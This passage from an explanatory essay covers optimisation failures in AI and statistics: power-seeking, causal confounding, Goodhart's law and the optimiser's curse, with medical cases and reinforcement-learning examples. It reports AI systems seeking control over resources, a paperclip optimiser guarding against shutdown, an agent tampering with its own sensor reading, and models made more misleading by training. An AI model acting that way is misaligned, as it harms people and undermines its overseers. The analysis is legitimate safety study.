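A policy with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4 scores −16. A policy with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1 − 1 = −2. The planner prefers the second policy, even though it misses the target on average, because its results vary less.

A planner with a modest harvest target might keep its yield steady by buying up the neighbours' water rights, so that a drought never leaves its field short. A planner that maximises average yield gains nothing from steadiness in itself. Switching to the modest target therefore removes the incentive to pursue an enormous harvest but adds an incentive to control whatever disturbs the harvest.

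The incentive to reduce variance weakens as the results become steadier. With the mean at 15, cutting the standard deviation from 4 to 2 gains 12 points, from 2 to 1 gains 3, and from 1 to 0.5 gains 0.75. If the objective subtracted one point for each of these cuts, the planner would stop before the last. Without that penalty, it keeps reducing the variance for as long as it can find a way.

An optimiser still has a reason to seek more control even when its goal accepts a range of yields. Suppose every yield between 13 and 17 tonnes scores 1, everything else scores 0, and yields follow a bell curve centred on 15. If more control halves the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, the chance of success rises from about 95% to over 99.9%.

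### From valuable control to seeking power

Arguments like this one support instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals will pursue them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats information, resources and open options as forms of power and asks what we can predict about an agent whose goals we don't know. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and models our ignorance by drawing its utility function at random.

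Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he proves that no suitable notion of power ranks every pair of options. For example, a deeper well and a larger warehouse open up different possibilities, and we may not be able to tell which the planner would choose without knowing its goal. He thinks the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

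Thorstad (2026) objects to an earlier step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Even if power would help an agent achieve a goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

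He is right that a positive value of control does not predict behaviour. But in his example other values hold him back, and an incomplete objective leaves out values of this kind. A planner that scores schedules only by their distance from 15 tonnes gives the neighbours no weight that could offset the value of their water.

Thorstad doubts that capable AI systems would be so narrow. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models can fill in values an instruction omits, but a reply in conversation is weak evidence about how a system will act after training on a narrow objective. In most of El and Zou's tests, training made the models more misleading despite instructions to stay truthful.

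### The case for a cautious optimiser

Uncertainty may also make an optimiser more cautious. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence, disputes Russell's remark about extreme values, arguing that an optimiser would push variables to extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly. A very intelligent system whose goal was to make paperclips might allow for undiscovered physics, or for distant rivals who would notice its factories and destroy it. It would therefore learn first, avoid irreversible steps and use only the resources it was sure it could spare.

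In the example with actions A and B, waiting to learn the state is better than choosing B immediately if the delay loses less than 20. Suppose instead that the optimiser cannot wait, but can try A, see at once whether it works, and switch to B with a loss of c if it doesn't. Its average is then 80 − c/2, which is better than B's 60 whenever c is less than 40. If it cannot undo A, choosing A averages only 50. An optimiser can therefore have a good reason to prefer actions it can undo, even if it has no concern for anyone's safety.

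This exposes a gap in the exchange argument, which doesn't account for uncertainty. But according to the same post, the cautious system would still start covering the universe in paperclips eventually. Caution changes when and how the optimiser acts, and once it has learned enough, it again has its original reason to sacrifice the values its goal omits.

Gathering information can also do harm. One reply to *AGI is likely to be cautious* points out that looking for dangers in distant parts of the universe might require a telescope that uses a good part of the Earth's resources, and some assurance that humans would not switch the system off in the meantime. Another objects that the post never considers whether seeking information would itself push variables to extremes. A third suggests that a reckless system would defeat a cautious one, which would make caution less useful if rivals are likely.

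An action that the optimiser can reverse can still harm people. The post concedes that a system might store humanity's DNA and then regard killing everyone as reversible. The invented planner might cut off one field's water for a season to learn how its crop responds to drought. The yield recovers the next year, so the planner has lost little and learned something useful, but a tenant who lived off that field may have lost the farm.

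### Variables missing from the model

An optimiser can hedge against a hidden factor, learn about it or control it only if it represents the factor in some form. If its model of the earlier example contains only the good state, it chooses A and expects 100, but gets 50 on average. It also calculates that information and control are worth nothing, as in the last row of the table of probabilities, so it has no reason to run the test that would reveal its mistake.

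*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) separates the gain from knowing that a state is possible from the gain from learning whether it has occurred. In the example, knowing that the bad state is possible leads the optimiser to choose B and is worth 10. Learning whether it has occurred is then worth another 20.

Quiggin's example has two equally likely states. Putting everything into preparing for one state yields 2 if that state occurs and 0 otherwise. A decision-maker who is aware of only one state gets 1 on average, and one who knows the true state in advance always gets 2, so awareness and information are together worth 1. If preparing for one state takes an equal amount away from the other, the whole gain comes from information. If the decision-maker can prepare for both with almost no extra resources, nearly all of it comes from awareness. The loss from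 overlooking a danger is therefore greatest when a precaution would have been cheap, such as a standby pump that nobody buys because they haven't thought of a breakdown.

Extra information can harm an optimiser that is unaware of some possibilities. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that such an agent can misread new information and do worse as a result, even if its beliefs about everything it is aware of are correct. In the standard model, where the agent is aware of every possibility, the value of information is never negative.

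An optimiser could prepare for surprises in general by keeping some money or water in reserve. This would help with a breakdown it had not foreseen, but it would not help the planner choose which sensor to buy, and spare water would not protect against beetles. A capable optimiser might also discover a missing variable through its own actions and then start hedging against it.

Discovery would not protect groundwater, however, because the planner's score would still not depend on it.

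## Why can a model that fits the data recommend the wrong action?

Soil quality, unlike groundwater, affects what the hypothetical planner learns from its records, because the farmers considered the soil when they decided how to water. The planner can therefore build a model that fits those records perfectly and still recommend the watering that produces fewer good harvests.

### The irrigation case in numbers

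Suppose half of the invented farm's fields have good soil and half have poor soil. The farmers heavily watered 80% of the fields with good soil and 20% of those with poor soil, and lightly watered the rest. Each harvest is either good or bad. On good soil, the chance of a good harvest is 0.70 with heavy watering and 0.80 with light watering. On poor soil, it is 0.30 with heavy watering and 0.40 with light. Light watering is therefore better by ten percentage points on both kinds of soil, perhaps because heavy watering washes nutrients out of the ground.

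With 200 fields, the farmers would on average get these results.

| | Heavy watering | Light watering |
|---|---|---|
| **Good soil** | 56 good harvests from 80 fields | 16 good harvests from 20 fields |
| **Poor soil** | 6 good harvests from 20 fields | 32 good harvests from 80 fields |
| **All fields** | 62 good harvests from 100 fields | 48 good harvests from 100 fields |

The planner has no soil data, so it can use only the bottom row. Heavy watering succeeded on 62% of fields and light watering on 48%, so it orders heavy watering everywhere. The poor fields now get heavy watering too, and the success rate is the average of 70% and 30%, which is 50%. Light watering everywhere would have given 60%. The farmers' mixture of heavy and light watering gave 55%, so the plan lowers the success rate, although the planner predicted an increase.

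The 14-point lead for heavy watering in the records is the sum of two effects. Heavy watering itself lowers the success rate by 10 points. But good soil, which raises the success rate by 40 points, is 60 percentage points more common among the heavily watered fields, and this adds 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. If the farmers had favoured good soil much less strongly when choosing which fields to water heavily, the records would have shown a lower success rate for heavy watering.

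The farmers could have made the same mistake. Anyone who compared the heavily watered fields with the others at harvest time would have concluded that heavy watering worked, which may be why the farmers kept doing it.

With a soil survey, the planner could compare fields that have the same soil and then average over the farm. Statisticians call this adjustment. If s stands for the type of soil, the two quantities are

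P(Y given X) = sum over s of P(Y given X, s) × P(s given X)

P(Y given do(X)) = sum over s of P(Y given X, s) × P(s)

The formulas differ only in how they weight the soil types. The first uses each type's share of the fields that got watering X, and the second uses its share of the whole farm. For heavy watering, the first gives 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62 and the second gives 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50.

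### Two graphs that fit the same records

A second model has a causal graph without soil, with a single arrow from watering to yield. In this model, the farmers chose heavy watering for half the fields for reasons unrelated to yield, and the chance of a good harvest is 0.62 with heavy watering and 0.48 with light. Both models predict that 31% of fields will have heavy watering and a good harvest, 19% heavy watering and a bad harvest, 24% light watering and a good harvest, and 26% light watering and a bad harvest. They fit the records equally well, but the second model recommends heavy watering everywhere, while the first recommends light.

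The farm cannot tell the two models apart by collecting more records of watering and yield, because both models predict the same four percentages. Data scientists often hold back some of their records to test a model's predictions, but both models would pass that test with the same score.

The two graphs are Markov equivalent. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines two graphs as Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independence statements. Such a statement means that two variables carry no information about each other once we know the values of certain others. When the records contain only watering and yield, the only possible statement is that the two are independent, and neither graph implies it. A graph with an arrow from yield to watering would also be equivalent. We can reject that graph because the harvest comes after the watering, but we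 know this from farming, not from the percentages.

A causal quantity is identified if the assumptions in the graph, together with the full distribution of the recorded variables, allow only one value for it. If the graph includes soil but the records don't, the effect of heavy watering is not identified, because different strengths for the soil arrows can produce the same records but imply different effects. Collecting more records of watering and yield alone would not fix this, but adding the soil survey would let the planner identify the effect with the adjustment formula.

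Under the graph without soil, the effect is identified, and the answer is 62%. That answer is wrong on this farm because the graph is wrong. Park and Lee point out that the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows, since an arrow only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules it out. The graph without soil is simpler but rests on a stronger assumption, that watering and yield have no common cause.

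Their own example shows that recording the confounder is sometimes not enough. A physician gives treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. None of the oldest patients recovers with either treatment. Suppose 40% of all patients would recover if everyone got A, and 30% if everyone got B. The recorded recovery rates would then be 0% for A and 37.5% for B. Recording each patient's age would explain why A looks so bad, but it would not show how well A works for younger patients, because none of them received it. Adjusting for a confounder requires some cases of every kind under every action. The invented farm meets this condition, since the farmers gave light watering to 20 of the good fields.

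Data from several environments can sometimes refute the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounder, and *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe) proposes a way to do this. Suppose a neighbouring farm has the same soils and crops, but its farmers ignore the soil when they water. Its records would show 50% success for heavy watering and 60% for light. If watering alone determined yield, and did so in the same way on both farms, the two farms' success rates should match. Because they differ, at least one of those assumptions must be false. Matching rates would not prove the assumptions true, since farmers on both farms might favour good soil to the same degree.

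### Acting on a variable that used to be a good sign

Heavy watering was a reliable sign of a good harvest while the farmers chose how much to water, but not once the planner made that choice. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure a causal Goodhart effect, in which an intervention changes the causal relationship between a measure and the goal, so the measure no longer tracks the goal. Their other variants are regressional, where choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate them; extremal, where the measure reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds; and adversarial, where other agents with their own goals break the relationship.

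Causal effects can be divided into three kinds by which variable the intervention sets. For example, suppose the farm's owners judge their crop's health by how green it looks to a drone's camera, and the planner tries to raise the camera's reading.

| What the planner sets | Causal graph | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A shared cause of goal and metric | Nitrogen affects both the crop's health and its colour | The planner spreads nitrogen until every field has plenty. Differences in colour that remain have other causes and say little about health |
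| An intermediary between goal and metric | Health affects leaf colour, which affects the reading | The planner sprays the leaves with green dye. The reading rises and the crop is no healthier |
| The metric itself | Any graph in which health and the reading are related | The planner changes the camera's settings. The reading rises and nothing in the field changes |

Setting a shared cause can help, since the extra nitrogen may well improve the crop, but it makes the metric less useful afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which are one reason pupils who do well on one test also do well on another. Scores on the two tests are then likely to be less closely related, so optimising one score further is a worse way to improve the other. If the planner instead sets an intermediary or the metric itself, the goal may not change at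 all.

The irrigation case is closest to the third row. Watering is the metric, and soil is the reason it was related to the harvest. This case is more harmful than dyed leaves or a badly set camera because watering itself reduces the harvest on this farm.

A regulator can cause one of these effects even if its model was correct before it acted. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Enough windmills in one area will change the wind there, so the relationship in the model will no longer hold.

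In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that a model that learns without taking the causal structure into account will end up optimising a proxy that diverges from the true goal. They distinguish between a classic confounder, a new structure they call mirror confounding, and a cascading structure they adapt from earlier work. Their formalism includes the variables the model learns from, as well as the goal, the proxy and any hidden variables. This matters for the planner because whether soil misleads it depends on which columns its data includes.

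### The dog and the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) uses a small simulated problem to test whether an optimiser avoids this mistake when it learns by acting instead of from old records. A dog must decide whether to wear its coat on a walk. High air pressure usually brings sun and low pressure rain. The dog cannot observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right nine times in ten. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high" without affecting the weather.

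The dog earns 8 points for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for walking in the rain with one. It loses 8 points if it makes the wrong choice about the coat, and 1 point for each period it spends indoors waiting or pressing the button. In the first experiment, the pressure in each period is equally likely to be high or low, whatever it was before.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. After the dog presses the button, the chance of sun is 50%, and the same decision earns nothing on average. A dog that presses the button at every low reading therefore averages about 2.1 points, while a dog that waits for a genuine high reading averages about 4.1.

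Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the problem, ten times each. DQN, which stores its past experiences and learns from samples of them, learned to press the button in all ten runs and averaged 2.05 points. A2C, which learns only from its current behaviour, learned to wait in all ten and averaged 4.15. When Ashton let the algorithms observe the pressure, neither learned to press the button. In a second experiment, where the pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, DQN again pressed the button in every run and A2C never did.

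DQN had pressed the button many times during training, so it had plenty of experience of intervening. Ashton's tentative explanation is that its memory did not include the previous action, so it averaged the rewards that followed a genuine high reading with those that followed a button press. That average made every high reading look promising. An optimiser that learns by acting therefore also needs to track which observations it has caused.

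Ashton used the algorithms' default settings and one very simple problem, and A2C's success could be specific to that problem. Ashton acknowledges that giving the dog a record of its past actions might solve the problem. But in a real application, the effects of an action might last longer than any record the designer thought to store.

### Does caution help?

In the post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that caution protects less well against causal mistakes than against regressional and extremal ones. A designer might instruct an optimiser to avoid plans with large side effects, but the optimiser would predict those side effects with the same faulty model it used to choose the plan. People who approve plans based on predicted outcomes have the same problem. Manheim's example is a campaign to remove birds that eat crops, planned by someone who doesn't know that the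 birds also eat pests.

One reply to the post was that a well-designed AI system would know its causal model might be wrong and would act conservatively when the risk was high. Manheim was not convinced that existing research dealt with the problem, but accepted that a system might be able to recognise where its causal understanding was weak and take extra care there.

Suppose the invented planner considers only the two models above and gives probability p to the one in which soil is a hidden common cause. Heavy watering everywhere then has an expected success rate of 0.62 − 0.12p, and light watering has one of 0.48 + 0.12p, so the planner prefers light watering only if p is above about 58%. But the farmers' records are equally likely under both models, so more records won't change p. If p starts at 30%, it will still be 30% after a century of records, and the planner will order heavy watering.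 The planner's uncertainty is useful mainly because it gives a reason to buy a soil survey or to choose the watering for a few fields at random.

Another reply was that the system should explain how its plan would raise the measure. If the goal is happiness and the plan is to raise scores on an online questionnaire by hacking into it, people can reject the plan without understanding how the hack works. Manheim objected that people often don't understand the domain well enough to judge such explanations. Explanations seem good for catching cases like the dyed leaves, but they would do little for the soil problem, since "heavier watering produces better harvests" sounds sensible.

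### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known project, begun in the mid-1990s, that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

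The project also tested a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that kept their risk low.

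The missing variable in this case was treatment, which lies on the path from asthma to death and so is not a confounder of the two. The model estimated asthmatic patients' risk under the care they usually got, but the decision depended on their risk if a doctor sent them home.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they could not read the networks well enough to find similar errors. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but which they could correct by changing a single weight.

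Caruana and colleagues reanalysed one of the old datasets with a newer method, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for some pairs of features, so a person can inspect each contribution as a graph. The dataset recorded 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

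The model also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but this time the researchers could see the term and either delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, and the researchers suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. The predicted risk was also lower for patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured, probably because doctors tend not to order that test for people who look healthy.

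A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the readable model was as accurate as the best of the original neural networks. If so, the hospitals would have lost no accuracy on this dataset by choosing a model they could inspect. But inspection depends on somebody recognising a suspicious pattern. Any doctor would find the asthma rule strange, but the rule about chronic lung disease needed further investigation. A treatment effect that agreed with medical intuition would probably pass unnoticed. Deleting a term from the model also doesn't reveal what the risk would be without treatment.

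### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of both. They trained their system, the AI Clinician, on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital, then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals.

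The researchers summarised each patient's condition every four hours as one of 750 states and allowed 25 combinations of doses. The system gained 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. It estimated from the records how each combination of doses changed a patient's state, then searched for the policy with the highest expected reward. The researchers built 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

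In the test hospitals, where the outcome was survival to the end of the hospital stay, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated median value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' policy. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses it recommended, and rose as doses were further above or below them.

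A confounder could produce that last result, even though it sounds convincing. Doctors may give unusual doses to patients who are doing badly for reasons missing from the data, and those patients are more likely to die whatever the dose. Such gaps are common. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that emergency patients often have no record at the hospital and that other illnesses that complicate sepsis frequently go unrecorded.

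In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used data on 19,275 sepsis patients and found that the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured treatments that doctors had rarely or never tried. They add that no statistical test on the data can confirm that all the confounders have been measured, so that judgement has to come from medical knowledge.

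They also showed how misleading a fitted model's estimates of how well its own recommendations would work can be. In their data, 21% of patients died, which corresponds to a value of about 30 for the doctors' policy. A value of 50 would mean nobody died. The model's estimates for the learned policy were as high as 70, which would require every patient to survive and also to leave intensive care much sooner.

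Researchers therefore often judge a new policy by importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. If the new policy always recommends one specific action, the estimate uses only patients whose doctors made the same choice at every step. Suppose doctors chose the recommended dose half the time and each patient had 13 decisions, about the average in Gottesman and colleagues' data. Only one patient in 2^13 = 8,192 would match at every step, or two or three of the 19,275 in their data. Gottesman and colleagues found that their estimates varied too much to support firm conclusions about which policy was best.

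In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions in the original paper. They argued that importance sampling favours a policy that departs from the doctors' choices in difficult cases, because the method then ignores those patients' deaths. They also tried to recreate the system with 5,366 patients, and their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

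Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model using a small part of the data and had picked out a single patient. This is a fair criticism of the recreation. They said the no-drug policy scored highly because its estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score could not come from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

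This answers only the simplest form of the objection. Among patients in the same recorded state, doctors may have given different doses to those who looked worse at the bedside, which would still bias the results. And if the method can rank giving no treatment above the doctors' decisions because of which patients went untreated, a high score is weak evidence for any other policy.

The reply also defended the model's fit to the data. The researchers simulated 2.5 million courses of illness under the doctors' policy, and the model predicted a mortality rate of 22.47%, when the actual rate was 22.5%. This is a good test of whether the model describes the care that patients received, but not of whether it is right about a different policy. On the invented farm, the model that omits soil reproduces the farmers' 55% success rate exactly, but is wrong by 12 percentage points when the planner waters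 every field heavily.

A simulation can reveal this kind of error because the true effects are known. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag generated artificial sepsis patients, hid their glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned a policy from the remaining data. The policy looked good under the usual evaluation but performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. The experiment was much simpler than real intensive care, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how badly it affected the AI Clinician.

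Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials in their original paper, and in their reply described the system as "nowhere near ready" to direct patients' treatment. They also restricted it to doses that doctors gave fairly often, which prevents the most reckless suggestions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation, but in the remaining states, almost a third of the total, doctors rarely chose the recommended dose.

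*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later used the AI Clinician to study whether clinicians accept treatment recommendations, and cited an estimate that models of this kind could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. If doctors follow a recommendation for some patients and reject it for others, their reasons may again include things that nobody recorded. Comparing the two groups of patients would then repeat the original problem, unless the advice was assigned to doctors or patients at random.

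## Does searching harder make hidden errors worse?

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and kept the one that looked best by a cautious estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its value was overestimated.

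### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the invented planner compares several watering schedules that would all produce the same yield. Its estimate for each schedule is the true yield plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one tonne. The schedule with the highest estimate is therefore the one with the most favourable error.

| Schedules compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in tonnes |
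|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overestimate keeps growing as the search gets larger, but slowly. Searching through 1,000 schedules instead of ten roughly doubles it.

The curse also applies when the schedules differ in value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let W be the schedule with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best.

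1. W's true value is no higher than B's, so W's estimate exceeds W's true value by at least as much as it exceeds B's true value.
2. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, so it exceeds B's true value by at least as much as B's own estimate does.
3. B's estimate is right on average, so that last difference averages zero.
4. The overestimate of W therefore averages zero or more.

The proof assumes only that each estimate is right on average. The figures in the table also assume that the true values are equal and that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

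The overestimate is smaller when the plans are easier to tell apart. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen plan's value by 0.54 standard deviations. *The Optimizer's Curse* originally gave 0.22, but in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a mistake in their simulation. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the gaps between plans grow.

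This effect is also smaller when plans share the same errors. If every schedule's estimate depends on the same fuel price forecast, a mistake in the forecast shifts every estimate and doesn't help one schedule beat another. The AI Clinician's 500 versions learned from the same hospital's records, so their errors were probably correlated too. But a shared error can still make every prediction wrong, as the missing soil data did.

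A longer search can still find a better plan, even though the plan falls further short of its predicted yield. Suppose the schedules' true yields also vary, with a standard deviation of one tonne, like the errors. On average, half of the top-ranked schedule's predicted advantage over a typical schedule is then real and half is error. The top-ranked of ten schedules is predicted to yield 2.2 tonnes more than average and yields 1.1 more, while the top-ranked of 1,000 is predicted to yield 4.6 more and yields 2.3 more.

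### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the decision-maker believed about such plans before analysing them. If true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ², and an estimate's error has variance σ², the best guess is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − μ).

The noisier the estimate, the closer the result is to μ. Suppose schedules on the farm yield 15 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Schedule A has an estimate of 18 tonnes with a standard error of 2, and schedule B has an estimate of 17 with a standard error of 0.5. The formula keeps a fifth of A's lead over the average, which gives 15.6 tonnes, and four fifths of B's, which gives 16.6, so the planner should choose B. If the prior and the error variances are right, the corrected estimates have no optimiser's curse, however many plans the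 planner compares.

Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those distributions. If the planner wrongly uses 0.5 for A's error too, it predicts 17.4 tonnes from A, chooses A and gets 15.6 on average.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that two papers proposed hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the plans themselves. But a list of estimates reveals only their total variance, τ² + σ². If that total is 5, the variance of true yields (τ²) may be 1 and the variance of errors (σ²) 4, or the reverse. The planner should keep a fifth of each lead in the first case and four fifths in the second. To separate the two variances, the planner needs repeated estimates of the same plan or the yields of plans that farmers have carried out. Even these data may reveal little about very large errors, which are rare in any sample but common among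 the winners of a long search.

The planner could also choose a schedule using half the records and estimate its yield from the other half. This removes the curse, because the errors in the second half did not affect the choice. However, the planner then has less data for choosing the schedule.

### Why rare, large errors matter

In the examples so far, searching harder at least improved the result. Whether it keeps doing so depends mainly on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

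Suppose the true goal G is a number between 0 and 1, the measure M is G plus an error, and the optimiser accepts only plans that score at least m on M. A worthless plan (G = 0) needs an error of at least m to pass, while a perfect plan (G = 1) needs an error of at least m − 1. The table compares their chances of passing for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x^2.5.

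| Score needed to pass | Perfect plan's advantage, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times likelier to pass | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 110 times | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 11 | 40,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

With normal errors, a stricter threshold favours good plans more strongly. With exponential errors, good plans keep the same advantage as the threshold rises. With power-law errors, that advantage disappears because an error of 11 is hardly rarer than an error of 10, so a high score is almost no evidence that the plan is good.

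El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind by examining the plans with the highest values of the measure M and shrinking that group. They call Goodhart's law weak when increasing M further doesn't help the goal G, and strong when it harms G. Exponentially distributed errors give the weak form. If G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the average error is 0.1, the expected value of G rises to about 0.9 and stays there as the group shrinks further.

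Power-law errors produce the strong form. If most errors are small, raising the threshold at first selects good plans, and the expected goal rises. Once the threshold is higher than any plan could score without a very large error, only plans with such errors pass, and the expected goal falls back to what a randomly chosen plan would give. On the farm, yield records that are usually accurate but occasionally have a misplaced decimal point could have this effect. A planner that compared ten schedules would rarely encounter such a record, but one that compared a million would almost certainly choose a schedule because of one.

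Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify cases by where the goal ends up:

- Under no Goodhart effect, the measure stays correlated with the goal among the top plans, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Under the benign form, the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Under the weak form, the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum.
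- Under the strong form, the expected goal falls to its minimum.

The power-law example counts as strong under the 2024 definition because more optimisation does harm, but only as weak under this definition because the goal's value falls to its average, not its minimum.

The light-tailed example, in which the goal and the error are both normally distributed, shows the benign form of the problem. If the goal has variance 1 and an independent error has variance 0.25, the expected goal rises by 0.8 for each unit of the measure, without limit. The correlation between the measure and the goal among the top plans still falls to zero, because those plans have nearly the same measure while their true values continue to differ.

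In their heavy-tailed example, a plan's true value follows an exponential distribution, and large errors are more likely when the true value is low. A plan with a very high score is therefore likely to be bad, and the expected true value falls to zero, its minimum, as the score rises. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what happens with independent errors, because a light-tailed error becomes very large only if the true value is very low.

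### Errors that depend on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results for exponential, normal and power-law errors all assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption, but only for their two examples. In the normal example, they require the goal to vary more than the error. Without that condition, even normal errors can be harmful. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the expected goal falls by 0.25 for each one-unit rise in the measure.

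El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove a worst case in which the error depends on the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. Optimising the measure then makes the expected goal fall without limit, and a designer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

When an unmeasured variable causes the error, the error seems unlikely to be independent of how good the schedule really is. Schedules may score highly by emptying the well, so the gap between measured yield and what the owners want is largest for the worst schedules.

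A simulation in the same paper shows how a modest mistake can lead to such errors. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate programs, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal score is 56,539, but the program with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a goal score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as suggestive, not strong, evidence about real recommendation systems.

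One rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule is too pessimistic in general. In an example from the same source where the goal also has a heavy tail, selection becomes harmful only at around the top one in four million options.

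### Overoptimised reward models

Language model developers often optimise against a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. It is difficult to measure how much this harms the answers, because people can't score millions of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the smaller models, and measured how the large model's score, which they treated as the true score, changed.

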